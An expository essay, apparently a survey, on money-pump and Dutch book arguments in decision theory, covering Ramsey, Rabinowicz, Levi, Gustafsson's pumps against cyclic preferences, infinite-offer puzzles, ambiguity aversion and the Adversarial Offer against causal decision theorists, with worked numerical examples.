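The idea that a possible loss can reveal a flaw is older than the money pump. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor".

Here is an example from *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*, retold with horses. Suppose an agent gives each of two horses a 50% chance of winning a race, but gives only a 75% chance that one or the other will win. A bettor sells the agent a bet on each horse for $10, and each bet pays $20 if that horse wins. He also buys a bet from the agent for $15, which pays him $20 if either horse wins. The agent loses $5 whether one of the horses wins or neither does.

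Ramsey regarded the laws of probability as an extension of logic to partial beliefs. Skyrms later called them conditions for valuing bets consistently "no matter how described". In the example, the two separate bets together pay the same as the single bet, but the agent values the pair at $20 and the single bet at $15. This is a mistake even if no one ever exploits it.

In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), Christensen agrees that no real exploiter is needed, and notes that he himself faces no clever bookmaker who knows his beliefs and can make him bet. But he thinks the flaw lies in the agent's beliefs rather than in how it values bets. Someone with no preferences at all could still be more confident of P than of "P or Q", and something would be wrong with those beliefs.

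Christensen's argument starts from the premise that a degree of belief makes certain odds fair, other things being equal. For example, someone who is two-thirds sure of a claim should regard a bet on it at 2:1 odds as fair. If a set of odds lets someone work out in advance how to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with a set of beliefs that makes them all fair. Christensen doesn't regard this as a conclusive proof.

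Christensen is more cautious about bets spread over time, because they may depend on beliefs that the agent holds at different times, and those beliefs need not agree. A money pump also takes time, but an agent with cyclic preferences has the whole cycle from the start. Christensen's caution is therefore less of a problem for Gustafsson than for people who use bets spread over time to criticise changes of belief.

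### An agent that distrusts its future beliefs

Rabinowicz designed a pump that works on agents with foresight, but he denies it shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. He thinks preferences and beliefs should be judged by their grounds as well as their effects. Cyclic preferences may have good grounds when options differ in many respects, and losing money is evidence only about their effects.

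To show that good grounds and bad effects can go together, he turns to beliefs. The Principle of Reflection requires an agent to trust its future beliefs. If P is its probability now and P′ its probability at some later time, then for any claim H,

P(H given that P′(H) = k) = k

An agent that expects someone to brainwash it has good reason to violate this principle. Christensen adds the examples of mental illness, drugs and fading memories. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), most philosophers find the principle implausible. Yet Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on an agent that violates it.

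Rabinowicz works through an example based on one by Christensen. Let E be the event that the agent's probability for H tomorrow is 1/2. The agent thinks that E has a probability of 1/5, and that if E happens, it will have become too sceptical about H, whose real chance will then be 3/4.

Today the bookmaker sells the agent two bets. One costs $1 and pays $5 if E happens. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if H is true, but the bookmaker refunds the price if E doesn't happen. The agent considers both fair, because 1/5 × $5 = $1 and 3/4 × $20 = $15. If E happens, the bookmaker returns tomorrow and offers $10 to buy back the bet on H. By then the agent considers that price fair, because 1/2 × $20 = $10.

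| What happens | Bet on E | Bet on H | Buy-back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, and H is true | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| E, and H is false | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Not E | −$1 | refunded | none | −$1 |

If E happens, the agent has sold one bet for $5 less than it paid and makes only $4 on the other bet. If E doesn't happen, it loses the $1 it bet on E. The agent loses $1 either way, even though it had good reason to distrust its future belief.

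### Why the bookmaker has to come back

Patrick Maher objected in 1992 that an agent that sees such a loss coming will refuse to bet. The agent then keeps its money if the bookmaker goes home, but Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that Maher had no reason to assume that he would.

Skyrms was discussing a different principle, conditionalization, which tells an agent how to revise its beliefs. After learning e, the agent's new probability for H should be its old probability for H given e. If the agent follows a rule that makes its new probability too low by δ, a bettor can inflict a sure loss of δ × P(e) for each dollar at stake. With a $20 stake and the numbers above, this gives the same loss as before:

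(3/4 − 1/2) × 1/5 × $20 = $1

Now suppose the bookmaker is persistent, so if E happens, he will make tomorrow's offer whatever the agent does today. If the agent refuses today's bets and E happens, it will accept $10 for a promise to pay $20 if H is true. Today it thinks this promise would cost $15 on average. Refusing today's bets therefore gives it an expected loss of 1/5 × $5 = $1, which equals the sure loss from accepting them.

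The bookmaker can break this tie by adding a small premium, say 10 cents, to each bet. The agent then expects to lose 98 cents if it refuses today's bets and 78 cents if it accepts them. So it accepts, although it knows it will lose 70 or 80 cents whatever happens.

Rabinowicz later pointed out that the agent only has to expect that it will treat tomorrow's offer the same way whatever it does today, so this does not require backward induction. The agent then gains 20 cents by accepting today's bets, whether or not it would accept tomorrow's. Doubts about how the agent would reason after a mistake, which are a problem for the money pump with repeated offers, therefore do not affect this case.

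Skyrms also asked whether the bookmaker would want to carry out his threat. Suppose he starts with the same probabilities as the agent but revises them correctly. If E happens, he still thinks H has a 75% chance, so he has a good reason to come back and pay $10 for a bet he values at $15. The dean, by contrast, might have to give up something valuable to carry out his threat. But the bookmaker must be able to take a risk, because if the agent refused the earlier bets, the bookmaker stands to win $10 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

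Skyrms concluded that foresight doesn't protect the agent, but he didn't think rationality requires an agent to avoid such losses whatever the consequences. For example, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to make him believe that he can sail safely towards them. If he adopted that belief now, he would no longer depart from conditionalization by holding it later, but Skyrms's proof doesn't imply that he should. An agent has to weigh the drawbacks of consistency against its benefits.

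Rabinowicz similarly argues that if an agent can rationally violate Reflection and still be exploitable, then exploitability alone doesn't prove that cyclic preferences are irrational.

The example also seems to cause trouble for the Principle of Unexploitability, because the agent knowingly loses money that it knows it would keep by refusing every bet. Gustafsson could reply that the fault lies in the agent's belief tomorrow, which the brainwashing has distorted. That reply is less convincing if the agent merely expects to forget some evidence, since forgetting isn't obviously irrational.

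Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, tries to explain why the Dutch book against violations of Reflection fails while others succeed. The proposal is that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. On this account, Dutch books support the laws of probability but not Reflection. That would save Ramsey's argument but leave open whether a money pump is more like the bets on horses or the bets on a future belief.

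Rabinowicz himself distinguishes cyclic preferences from violations of Reflection. An agent that violates Reflection expects its judgement to get worse, whereas one with cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same.

### The couple who lose money together

Rabinowicz responds to this difference with the example of a married couple. An exploiter can pump them although neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and the three bets work on them too. Suppose the wife thinks her husband is too sceptical about H, and so gives H a probability of 3/4 if he gives it 1/2. The bookmaker sells her the bet on E and the bet on H. If her husband does give H a probability of 1/2, the bookmaker buys back the bet on H from him for $10.

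The couple lose $1 whatever happens. Each bet is fair given the beliefs of the spouse who makes it, and both can see what the bookmaker is doing. The wife doesn't have to adopt a belief she considers mistaken just because they share their money. Rabinowicz thinks an agent at different times is in much the same position.

Gustafsson answers Brian Hedden's similar comparison to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Gustafsson points out that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. An agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and knows at each offer what it has already done, so it should be able to coordinate with itself.

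This reply also weakens the comparison with the couple, who lose money because they disagree about B and C. In the upfront pump, the agent's loss can't come from a disagreement between its earlier and later selves, because it already prefers C to A when it hears the first offer and so agrees with the choice it would make at the last offer.

But the coffee drinker still has a sensible reason for each of her preferences between one, two and three lumps of sugar, so Gustafsson's reply doesn't show that the cycle lacks good grounds. Gustafsson thinks these reasons aren't enough if the preferences together force her to pay for nothing. Rabinowicz disagrees because he judges each decision separately.

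### Levi's objection to losses spread over time

The philosopher Isaac Levi goes further than Rabinowicz and rejects every argument based on losses spread over time. He accepts arguments based on bets that an agent makes all at once, because he thinks nobody can rationally choose an option when another available option is better in every case. The agent that accepts all three bets on the horses could have refused them all, and would then have been better off whatever happened.

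In the money pump with repeated offers, the agent never has the option of refusing all three offers. At the first offer, it can accept or refuse only that one, and it can predict its later answers but can't control them. Levi compares its payments to a tax on cyclic preferences. The agent would be richer without the tax, but having to pay it doesn't show that the agent is irrational.

Rabinowicz replies that he gave the agent no control over its later choices to make its loss unavoidable, and that the example can easily be changed. Suppose the agent could decide on all three offers at the start but doesn't think to, because it always considers offers one at a time. Refusing all three would then be an available option that it overlooked, just as refusing all the bets on the horses was. Levi can't consistently accept one argument and reject the other on the ground that the better option was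 unavailable.

Levi could say that the agent's carelessness in overlooking such an option is to blame, rather than the cycle. But the same criticism would apply to the agent that bets on the horses, and Rabinowicz accepts this. In 2000, he still thought that falling for a set of bets offered all at once would prove that something was badly wrong with a person, though anyone with a little logical insight would refuse them. In his later reply to Levi, he denies that either kind of argument can prove an attitude irrational.

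He thinks the arguments support a conditional conclusion instead. Anyone who wants to make decisions without planning them all together has a reason to avoid attitudes that would cause them losses if they did. The reason is strongest for decisions spread over time, because people find those hardest to plan together. It also depends on how likely the losses are. Someone who will never meet an exploiter has little reason of this kind to give up cyclic preferences, whereas Gustafsson's argument applies to her as much as to anyone else.

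### When the offers never end

If a pump only has to be possible, the exploiter may have powers that nobody has in real life, such as the ability to make infinitely many offers. He could make them all within an hour by waiting half an hour after the first, a quarter of an hour after the second, and so on. Such an exploiter seems able to take money even from agents whose preferences have nothing wrong with them. If so, money-pump arguments would wrongly imply that those preferences are irrational.

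In the infinite pump, the agent starts with A and gains a dollar from each offer it accepts. It can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it must return all of it and pay an extra dollar, which leaves it with A−.

Gustafsson answers that an agent that expected to accept every offer would refuse the first, so rationality can't require it to accept them all.

He also argues that rationality does not permit the agent to accept every offer. He suggests that an agent should not choose an option if it could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could lead to A−, which is worse than the A the agent would keep by refusing it.

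The agent can't avoid this danger by always ending the series at once. The exploiter might begin by asking for 50 cents to go away, and ending the series would then mean paying him. Gustafsson tentatively advises refusing to pay and then keeping A. He also considers letting chance decide at each offer, with a small fixed probability of refusing. The agent would be certain to stop eventually if it followed the result, but it might be tempted to randomize again.

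Wherever the agent stops, it could have had more money by stopping later, so even an agent with faultless preferences must miss a gain. Gustafsson therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a gain. The exploiter may be imaginary, but the pump must still make the agent pay him for something it could have kept without paying.

The puzzle of the numbered dollar bills shows how large a missed gain can be. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius imagine an endless stack of bills numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. An agent that starts with no money makes a series of choices. At the nth choice, it can either take one bill from the top of the stack, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills and then return the lowest-numbered bill it has, which the other party destroys.

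At the first choice, the larger option gives the agent bills 1 to 4 and destroys bill 1, for a gain of $3 instead of $1. At the second, it gives the agent bills 5 to 12 and destroys bill 2, for a gain of $7. After ten such choices, the agent has $4,082, whereas an agent that always took one bill would have $10.

But if the choices go on forever, the agent that always takes the larger option ends with nothing, because it loses bill 1 at the first choice, bill 2 at the second, and so on for every bill. The agent that takes one bill each time loses none and ends with infinitely many. According to *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002), two attempts to dissolve the puzzle misunderstood how it works.

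On Gustafsson's distinction, this agent has missed an enormous gain but hasn't paid for anything, since it started with nothing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a version in which the agent does pay. A bank charges Donald a million dollars to take part. At each step, the bank gives him ten numbered roubles if he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. He gains nine roubles each time but ends with none. Foresight is enough to protect him, because if he predicts that he will accept every offer, he can see that taking part is worthless and refuse to pay.

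Another of their examples is harder to escape. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat whatever she takes, but she must leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If she refuses a piece, Satan still offers the next one.

Suppose Eve is sure that taking this piece of the apple won't affect her later choices. If she will take only finitely many other pieces, she can take this one without being expelled from the Garden. If she will take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, so she may as well have more apple. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and is expelled. *Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg* compares the predicament of agents who reason like this to having intransitive preferences.

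Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that Eve is rational to take every piece. In their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself to a plan, and this inability isn't irrational. They conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force when there are infinitely many bets.

Gustafsson's answer doesn't help Eve, because it relies on the agent being able to end the series by refusing the first offer. Satan keeps making offers after a refusal, so Eve lacks that protection, much as an agent with cyclic preferences lacks it against a persistent exploiter. Satan could also make money from an agent that reasons like Eve. Suppose he offers 50 cents, then 25 cents, then half as much each time, and charges $10 to anyone who accepts infinitely many offers. The agent receives $1 in total and pays $10, although it could have refused every offer and lost nothing.

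If this agent is rational, Gustafsson's two principles are too strong, because they would make an ordinary preference for more money irrational. He could limit them to finite series of offers, which would leave the upfront pump untouched, but Arntzenius and colleagues call such a restriction a "craven line of retreat". This case also weakens the appeal to rational luck. If an agent with faultless preferences can lose money just because it meets an exploiter with endless offers, Gustafsson needs another reason to think that meeting an exploiter with three offers could never have the same result.

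## What the exploiter must know about the agent

Gustafsson stipulates that the imaginary exploiter knows the agent's preferences. A real exploiter has to find out which options the agent prefers to which, how much the agent would pay to act on each preference, what it counts as an outcome, and how it chooses when it faces a series of offers. If the exploiter is wrong about any of these, it can end up with an unwanted swap and no fee.

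### How much the agent will pay

Gustafsson derives the existence of a suitable A− from an assumption he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. If a rational agent prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X for which

X ≻ X− ≻ Y

In other words, every strict preference has some margin, and a small enough loss will not reverse it.

For an argument about rationality, it is enough that such a loss exists, but an exploiter has to decide how much to charge. In the upfront pump, where the agent pays at the start to avoid an offer of B, that amount depends only on the margin between A and B, because the later trades cost the agent nothing. If the exploiter asks for more than that margin, the agent refuses, takes B at the next offer and pays nothing.

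Some invented numbers show what ignorance of the margin costs. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and swapping B for A costs the exploiter $4. If the exploiter asks for f dollars, the agent pays with probability 1 − f/10 and otherwise takes B. The exploiter's average gain is

f(1 − f/10) − 4f/10 = 0.6f − f²/10

The best price is $3, which brings in 90 cents on average. An exploiter that knew each agent's margin could charge just under it and earn almost $5 on average. If the swap cost $10 or more, an exploiter that didn't know the margin could not profit at any price.

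The margin might also be too small to use. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a forum post, argues that there may be no payment small enough for the agent to accept. If a cent is too much, the usual remedy is a lottery with a tiny chance that the agent loses a dollar. But the agent might insist on a probability lower than anyone could physically produce. About 30 coin tosses give one chance in a billion, but nobody could toss enough coins to produce a chance of one divided by Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits. The post adds that an agent might violate continuity and so reject any chance of paying, however small.

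One reader replied that a lottery ticket should be good enough in practice. The exploiter buys one, and the agent pays $1 if the ticket wins. The answer was that one chance in a billion might still be too much for this agent, since only its own preferences determine what is low enough. That answer is fair, but an exploiter would have little reason to dispute it, because at one chance in a billion per trade and one trade a second, it would wait more than thirty years, on average, for its first dollar.

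The post concludes that an agent like this is almost indistinguishable from one that values A, B and C equally, except that it would gladly go round the cycle for free as often as asked, as long as trading took no effort. An exploiter could profit from that only if somebody else paid it for each trade. So the objection leaves a gap in Gustafsson's argument, but only for agents that no exploiter would bother with. Even an agent with an ordinary margin may not be worth the trouble. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, another forum post, suggests small gains per trade as one possible reason why real pumps are hard to find.

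### What the agent counts as an outcome

In *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a traveller keeps paying $1 to move around a ring of cities. The traveller may want to follow a route between the cities rather than be in any particular one.

An agent who keeps paying a bus company to move her between cities may have cyclic preferences among them as places to live, or she may just like travelling. The company has no reason to care which, as long as she keeps paying. An exploiter that wanted to switch to the upfront pump would have to find out. It would ask her for $1 to stay in city A. If she refused, it would offer her a free move to B, and then one to C if she turned B down. She pays if she has cyclic preferences, but if she likes travelling, she keeps her dollar and takes a free trip.

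In a discussion of *A confusion about preference orderings*, one participant defended the usual practice of leaving moves between outcomes out of the theory, but accepted that the money-pump argument then rests on a substantive assumption. The agent must end up with something it likes less than what it had. Ending up in a state it will later pay to leave is not enough, since a person can rationally pay to leave a city.

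The blogger imagines a very powerful exploiter that looks into the agent's brain, sees what kind of thing it wants and builds a pump from that. Even this might not be enough, because the agent could still regard the whole series of trades as worthwhile. If the exploiter also controls how the agent interprets the offers, it wins trivially, since anyone who controls an essential part of an agent's thinking can exploit it. For example, an exploiter that could make a bruised apple look better than a fresh one, and then reverse the effect, could repeatedly sell the same two apples to anyone, even a buyer with orderly preferences.

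The equal-knowledge condition doesn't clearly stop an exploiter from changing how the agent sees an offer, because that need not involve hiding a fact from her. Gustafsson's pumps rule this out by keeping the agent's preferences constant throughout the series.

### A− when I could have had A

An agent may distinguish A− from "A− when I could have had A" and prefer B to the latter. Such an agent refuses the first offer in the upfront pump and accepts B at the next, so it loses A but pays no fee.

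To keep A as well, the agent needs a similar distinction at the last offer. It might distinguish C from "C after I had decided to keep A", and prefer A to the second. It can then refuse all three offers without acting against its preferences. This is the fine-grained form of resoluteness, in which keeping to the plan is part of the outcome. An exploiter that had only asked the agent to compare A, B and C would find a cycle but earn nothing from it.

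Gustafsson limits such distinctions with the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. Under this principle, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between having one for certain and having the other for certain. Since he thinks rationality requires indifference between A− and A− with a missed chance of A, an agent that prefers A− to B must also prefer A− with the missed chance to B.

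The principle seems to lead to a contradiction in the case of the coffee drinker and her lumps of sugar. If she must be indifferent between cups that she can't tell apart, one lump is the same outcome as two, and two lumps are the same outcome as three. If "the same" means identical, one lump must also be the same outcome as three, but those taste different to her. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, while a cup with two does not. That is a noticeable difference between one lump and two, so she need not be indifferent between them.

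Regret is a harder case. Someone who pays for what she could have had for free may feel foolish, and it is hard to see why rationality would forbid her to mind that. Gustafsson allows Maurice to care about being a coward, but not about which alternatives he had, as such. By the same reasoning, someone who regrets paying may care about feeling foolish, but not about the missed chance as such.

The exploiter is then selling A− together with an unpleasant feeling. Suppose she would pay up to m dollars to have A rather than B, and that avoiding the feeling is worth r dollars to her. The exploiter can charge her f dollars only if

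f + r < m

If r is as large as m, no fee is small enough unless the regret shrinks along with the fee. The margin assumption doesn't solve this, because it guarantees a small souring of A but not that she could buy it without regret when A was free. Gustafsson could reply that the pump only has to be possible, and that she might take a pill against regret before the offers start. The argument would then succeed, but a real exploiter would have to supply the pill.

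The principle also can't settle the dispute about the missed chance. We can use it to decide which outcomes to treat as the same only once we know which indifferences rationality requires, and a defender of fine-grained resoluteness denies that rationality requires indifference to having missed the chance. Gustafsson's view fits well with decision-tree separability, which implies that an agent choosing between A− and B should choose the same way whether or not it once had the chance of A. But defenders of resolute choice have usually already given up separability.

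### Choosing a pump to suit the agent

An exploiter can know an agent's margins and outcomes exactly and still choose the wrong pump if it doesn't know whether the agent is sophisticated or myopic. The standard pump works on a myopic agent, but a sophisticated agent stops it. The upfront pump, which Gustafsson (2024) restates in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, takes a fee from a sophisticated agent. A myopic agent that has A, however, will refuse A−, refuse B, and then take C without paying.

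The exploiter must also worry about Ahmed's self-regulating agent, which avoids options that could lead to a result it would never have picked. After this agent refuses A− in the upfront pump, B and C are both results it might have picked, so it takes the one it prefers, B. The exploiter has then swapped B for A without collecting a fee.

Cantwell's three-way pump gets round self-regulation by souring all three goods:

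A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ B− ≻ C ≻ C− ≻ A

The agent takes the soured good from whichever of the three pairs it picks.

But the exploiter can't tell which soured good it will have to hand over. Suppose A is worth $6 to the exploiter, B $9 and C $12, and the fee is $1. The agent hands over its A and is equally likely to pick any of the pairs. On average, the exploiter gives up a good worth $9 for one worth $6, so it loses $2 even after collecting its fee. Gustafsson notes that the agent may not look foolish either, because if it ends with C−, it has something it prefers to the A it started with.

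In Gustafsson's pump against self-regulation, chance rather than the agent's choice determines the goods. The agent holds a ticket whose prize depends on two independent events, one with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 1/2. This gives three cases, each with probability 1/3.

| What the agent ends with | First event happens | Only the second happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
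| If it keeps the ticket and its prize | A | B | C |
| If it accepts the soured ticket | A− | B− | C− |
| If it refuses, then trades after the draw | C−− | A−− | B−− |

The agent prefers C−− to A, A−− to B, and B−− to C, so refusing the soured ticket leads to the bottom row whatever the draw.

Gustafsson compares the lower two rows by probability to show that the agent should accept the soured ticket. He assumes that a rational agent prefers one gamble to another that offers worse versions of the same prizes with the same probabilities.

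An agent with cyclic preferences might compare the rows column by column instead. It would then prefer the bottom row, because it prefers C−− to A−, A−− to B−, and B−− to C−. Gustafsson's assumption rules this out. But an agent that compared the rows this way would not save any money, because it would refuse the soured ticket, wait for the draw and pay twice.

The exploiter also benefits. After the draw, it gives C for A, A for B or B for C, each with a probability of 1/3. These swaps cancel out on average, whatever the goods are worth to it. With the values above, it loses $6 if it gives C for A and gains $3 in either of the other cases. Its average profit is therefore two fees, though it can lose $4 in a single run.

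Myopic and naive agents also end up in the bottom row. Both refuse the soured ticket because they prefer the original, and after the draw they have no later choices to plan for, so they take the good they prefer. This is not strictly a money pump against them, because an agent that draws A and pays for C has bought something it couldn't have had for free. But an exploiter that sells to many such agents will make money.

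The table shows how each kind of agent responds to the pumps against cyclic preferences.

| Pump | Myopic | Naive | Sophisticated | Self-regulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pays | may pay | stops with C | stops with C |
| Repeated offers | pays | may pay | pays if it still trusts itself after a mistake | stops with B |
| Upfront | takes C | takes B or C | pays | takes B |
| Ticket | pays twice | pays twice | pays once | pays once |

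An exploiter that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces would benefit from a single series of offers that works on every kind. Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (*Mind*, April 2025) presents one.

The upfront pump requires no more foresight than a minimally sophisticated agent has, and such an agent predicts its own rational choices only at offers it can reach without making a mistake. With a universal pump, the exploiter doesn't need to know whether the agent ignores later offers, plans without asking whether it will keep to the plan, or predicts its own choices. The exploiter still needs to know that the agent has cyclic preferences and that it isn't resolute. As *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out, even the sophisticated agents in these arguments obey decision-tree separability, which a resolute agent violates.

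### Agents who dislike unclear odds

An exploiter may not need an agent with cyclic preferences. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, describe a pump for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive but who dislike betting when they have little evidence about the odds.

The standard example, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed in 1961, uses two urns. The clear urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls. The unclear urn also contains red and black balls, but the agent doesn't know how many of each. Someone will draw a ball from each urn, and each ticket pays $100 if the ball from a particular urn is a particular colour. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a ticket on red from the clear urn to a ticket on red from the unclear urn, and the same is true for black. Ellsberg was sympathetic to such agents and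 denied that they were "throwing away utility".

The pump relies on someone looking at both balls and telling the agent only whether their colours match. If they do, the two red tickets pay in exactly the same cases, and so do the two black ones. The agent then has no reason to prefer the clear ticket in either colour.

If the colours differ, the clear red ticket pays exactly when the unclear black one does, and the unclear red ticket pays exactly when the clear black one does. An agent that still preferred clear red to unclear red would therefore have to prefer unclear black to clear black. So for at least one colour, the agent prefers the clear ticket now but knows it will stop preferring it, whichever news it hears.

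Call the clear ticket in that colour X and the unclear one Y. The exploiter needs two small sourings for which

X ≻ X− ≻ X−− ≻ Y

For example, if the agent would pay $5 to avoid the unclear urn, X− might be the ticket with a $1 charge and X−− the ticket with a $2 charge. The agent starts with X−, and the exploiter offers to exchange it for X−−. If the agent accepts, the series ends. If it refuses, it learns whether the colours match and can then exchange X− for Y.

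After either piece of news, the agent likes Y at least as much as X, so it prefers Y to X− and would accept the exchange. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to Y. Before the news, the agent prefers X−− to Y, so it pays the second dollar, although it could have kept X− by refusing both offers. The agent starts with X− rather than X because the news may leave it indifferent between X and Y, in which case the first charge makes it prefer Y.

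Elga and Gustafsson need few assumptions about such agents. The agent's preferences stay complete and transitive when it gets new evidence, its preferences among prizes don't change, and it knows what offers are coming. It always prefers a ticket to a souring of that ticket, its preferences have margins, and it needs only minimal sophistication. It also ignores possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. For instance, someone who learns that a lottery's winning number is either 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by what they pay for those two numbers.

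Earlier results required more. In 1988, Teddy Seidenfeld relied on a strong form of backward induction that covers choices after mistakes. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that a naive agent could end up with a result that was worse, whatever happened, than another it could have had, but they thought sophistication would prevent this.

The exploiter doesn't need to know how the agent handles unclear odds, whether by assuming the worst, using a range of probabilities or some method nobody has yet described. But it does need to know which colour to use. Suppose the exploiter chooses red, but the agent would still prefer the clear red ticket after hearing that the colours differ. The agent can refuse the first offer, keep its clear ticket if the colours differ, and exchange it for the unclear one if they match. If they match, the unclear ticket is just as good and comes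 without the $1 charge, so the exploiter has only given the agent a chance of a refund. An agent that treats red and black alike would be indifferent after either piece of news, and the exploiter could use either colour.

The argument does not cover all ambiguity-averse agents. An agent might use clear odds only to break ties, and so pay nothing for them. Elga and Gustafsson do not count such an agent as ambiguity-sensitive, because it behaves like some agents that don't mind unclear odds. The forum post dismisses cycles without a margin for much the same reason. The argument also does not cover agents whose dislike of unclear odds leaves gaps in their preferences. These agents can try the defences that Thornley and Petersen propose.

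A resolute agent could also escape by deciding to keep the clear ticket whatever news it hears. It could do this, for example, by still caring about what the tickets would have paid in cases that the news has excluded. Elga and Gustafsson's assumption about evidence rules this out, and they find the assumption plausible whether or not one accepts ambiguity aversion. They also acknowledge that more support is needed to infer that an agent is irrational because it is open to a pump, including a proof that suitable agents without this sensitivity escape.

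Naive and myopic agents need a different series of offers. The agent now starts with Y+, the unclear ticket with a small bonus, and X is soured only slightly, so that

X ≻ X− ≻ Y+ ≻ Y

The exploiter offers X− for Y+. A myopic agent accepts because it prefers X−. A naive agent accepts because its favourite plan is to get X− and keep it. After the news arrives, the exploiter offers Y for X−. Both agents now prefer Y, so they accept, and they have lost the bonus for nothing.

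A sophisticated agent would foresee this and keep Y+. A myopic or naive agent, if offered the series designed for sophisticated agents, would refuse X−−, hear the news and exchange X− for Y without paying anything more. An exploiter using these two series therefore still has to know whether the agent predicts its own choices.

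## How well the exploiter must predict the agent's choices

An exploiter that can predict an agent's choices may be able to take its money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who profits from a buyer whose only aim is to have more money. She exploits the way he makes decisions, and her power depends only on the probability that she predicts his choice correctly.

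The buyer follows causal decision theory, which judges an option by what it would cause. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer affect what is in them. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so usually get $1 million. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, shows that the two theories differ in one term:

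Causal value of a = Σ P(K) D(a, K)

Evidential value of a = Σ P(K | a) D(a, K)

K is a way the world might be, and D(a, K) is how good it would be to choose a if K were true. Evidential decision theory weights D(a, K) by the probability of K given a, while causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability of K.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he cannot choose at random.

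The box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so his average loss is

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

He would lose nothing by buying neither box, which is what evidential decision theory recommends.

A causal buyer instead considers how likely each box is to contain money, whatever he does now. Each box contains $3 unless the seller predicted that he would buy it. She can't have predicted both, so at least one box contains money, and the two probabilities add up to at least 1. At least one box therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. It costs $1, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth only 75 cents.

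Let X be the prize and p the seller's accuracy. She makes money on average if (1 − p)X is less than $1, and the buyer is sure to buy if X is more than $2. She can therefore exploit him with any prize for which

2 < X < 1/(1 − p)

With a $3 prize she must be right more than two-thirds of the time. With a smaller prize, any edge over chance is enough.

| Accuracy | Prizes that work | Average profit per sale, at most |
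|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | 2 cents |
| 55% | $2 to $2.22 | 10 cents |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | 50 cents |
| 90% | $2 to $10 | 80 cents |

A less accurate seller needs more capital because she has to cover more losses from bad luck. If the prize is $2.10, a seller with 55% accuracy needs about 1,400 sales to reduce her chance of being behind to one in 40, while a seller with 75% accuracy needs 20.

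The seller's accuracy can be below 50% if she offers more boxes. With ten boxes, the buyer must think that at least one has a 90% chance of containing money, so he buys if the prize is above $1.11. She then profits with any accuracy above 10%, again the rate she would achieve by guessing.

### Paying to cancel the sale

The causal buyer in the Adversarial Offer might make money by luck, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that makes his loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents.

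On Monday the buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one. He treats that purchase like any other future event, and expects to lose an average of 25 cents on it. So, like the agent in the upfront pump, he pays to avoid his own later choice. He gives up the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. He would do the same if he followed evidential decision theory on Monday, as long as he expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday.

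The seller does not need to predict what the buyer will do on Monday, but her accuracy limits what she can charge. At 55% accuracy, she can get at most 10 cents. Since the buyer pays to cancel the sale, nobody tests her prediction. A seller who falsely convinced him that she was 75% accurate could collect the same 20 cents, but that would show only that he was misinformed.

### Letting someone else predict

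A seller who has predicted the buyer's choice seems to know something the buyer doesn't, which would violate the equal-knowledge condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and give them to the seller, who never looks inside. She then knows exactly as much about their contents as the buyer does.

The seller no longer needs to predict the buyer's choices herself, as long as someone who can predict them supplies her with boxes. The buyer knows all the rules and agrees that the box he buys will probably be empty, so he can't blame his loss on missing information about the offer.

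### Tossing a coin

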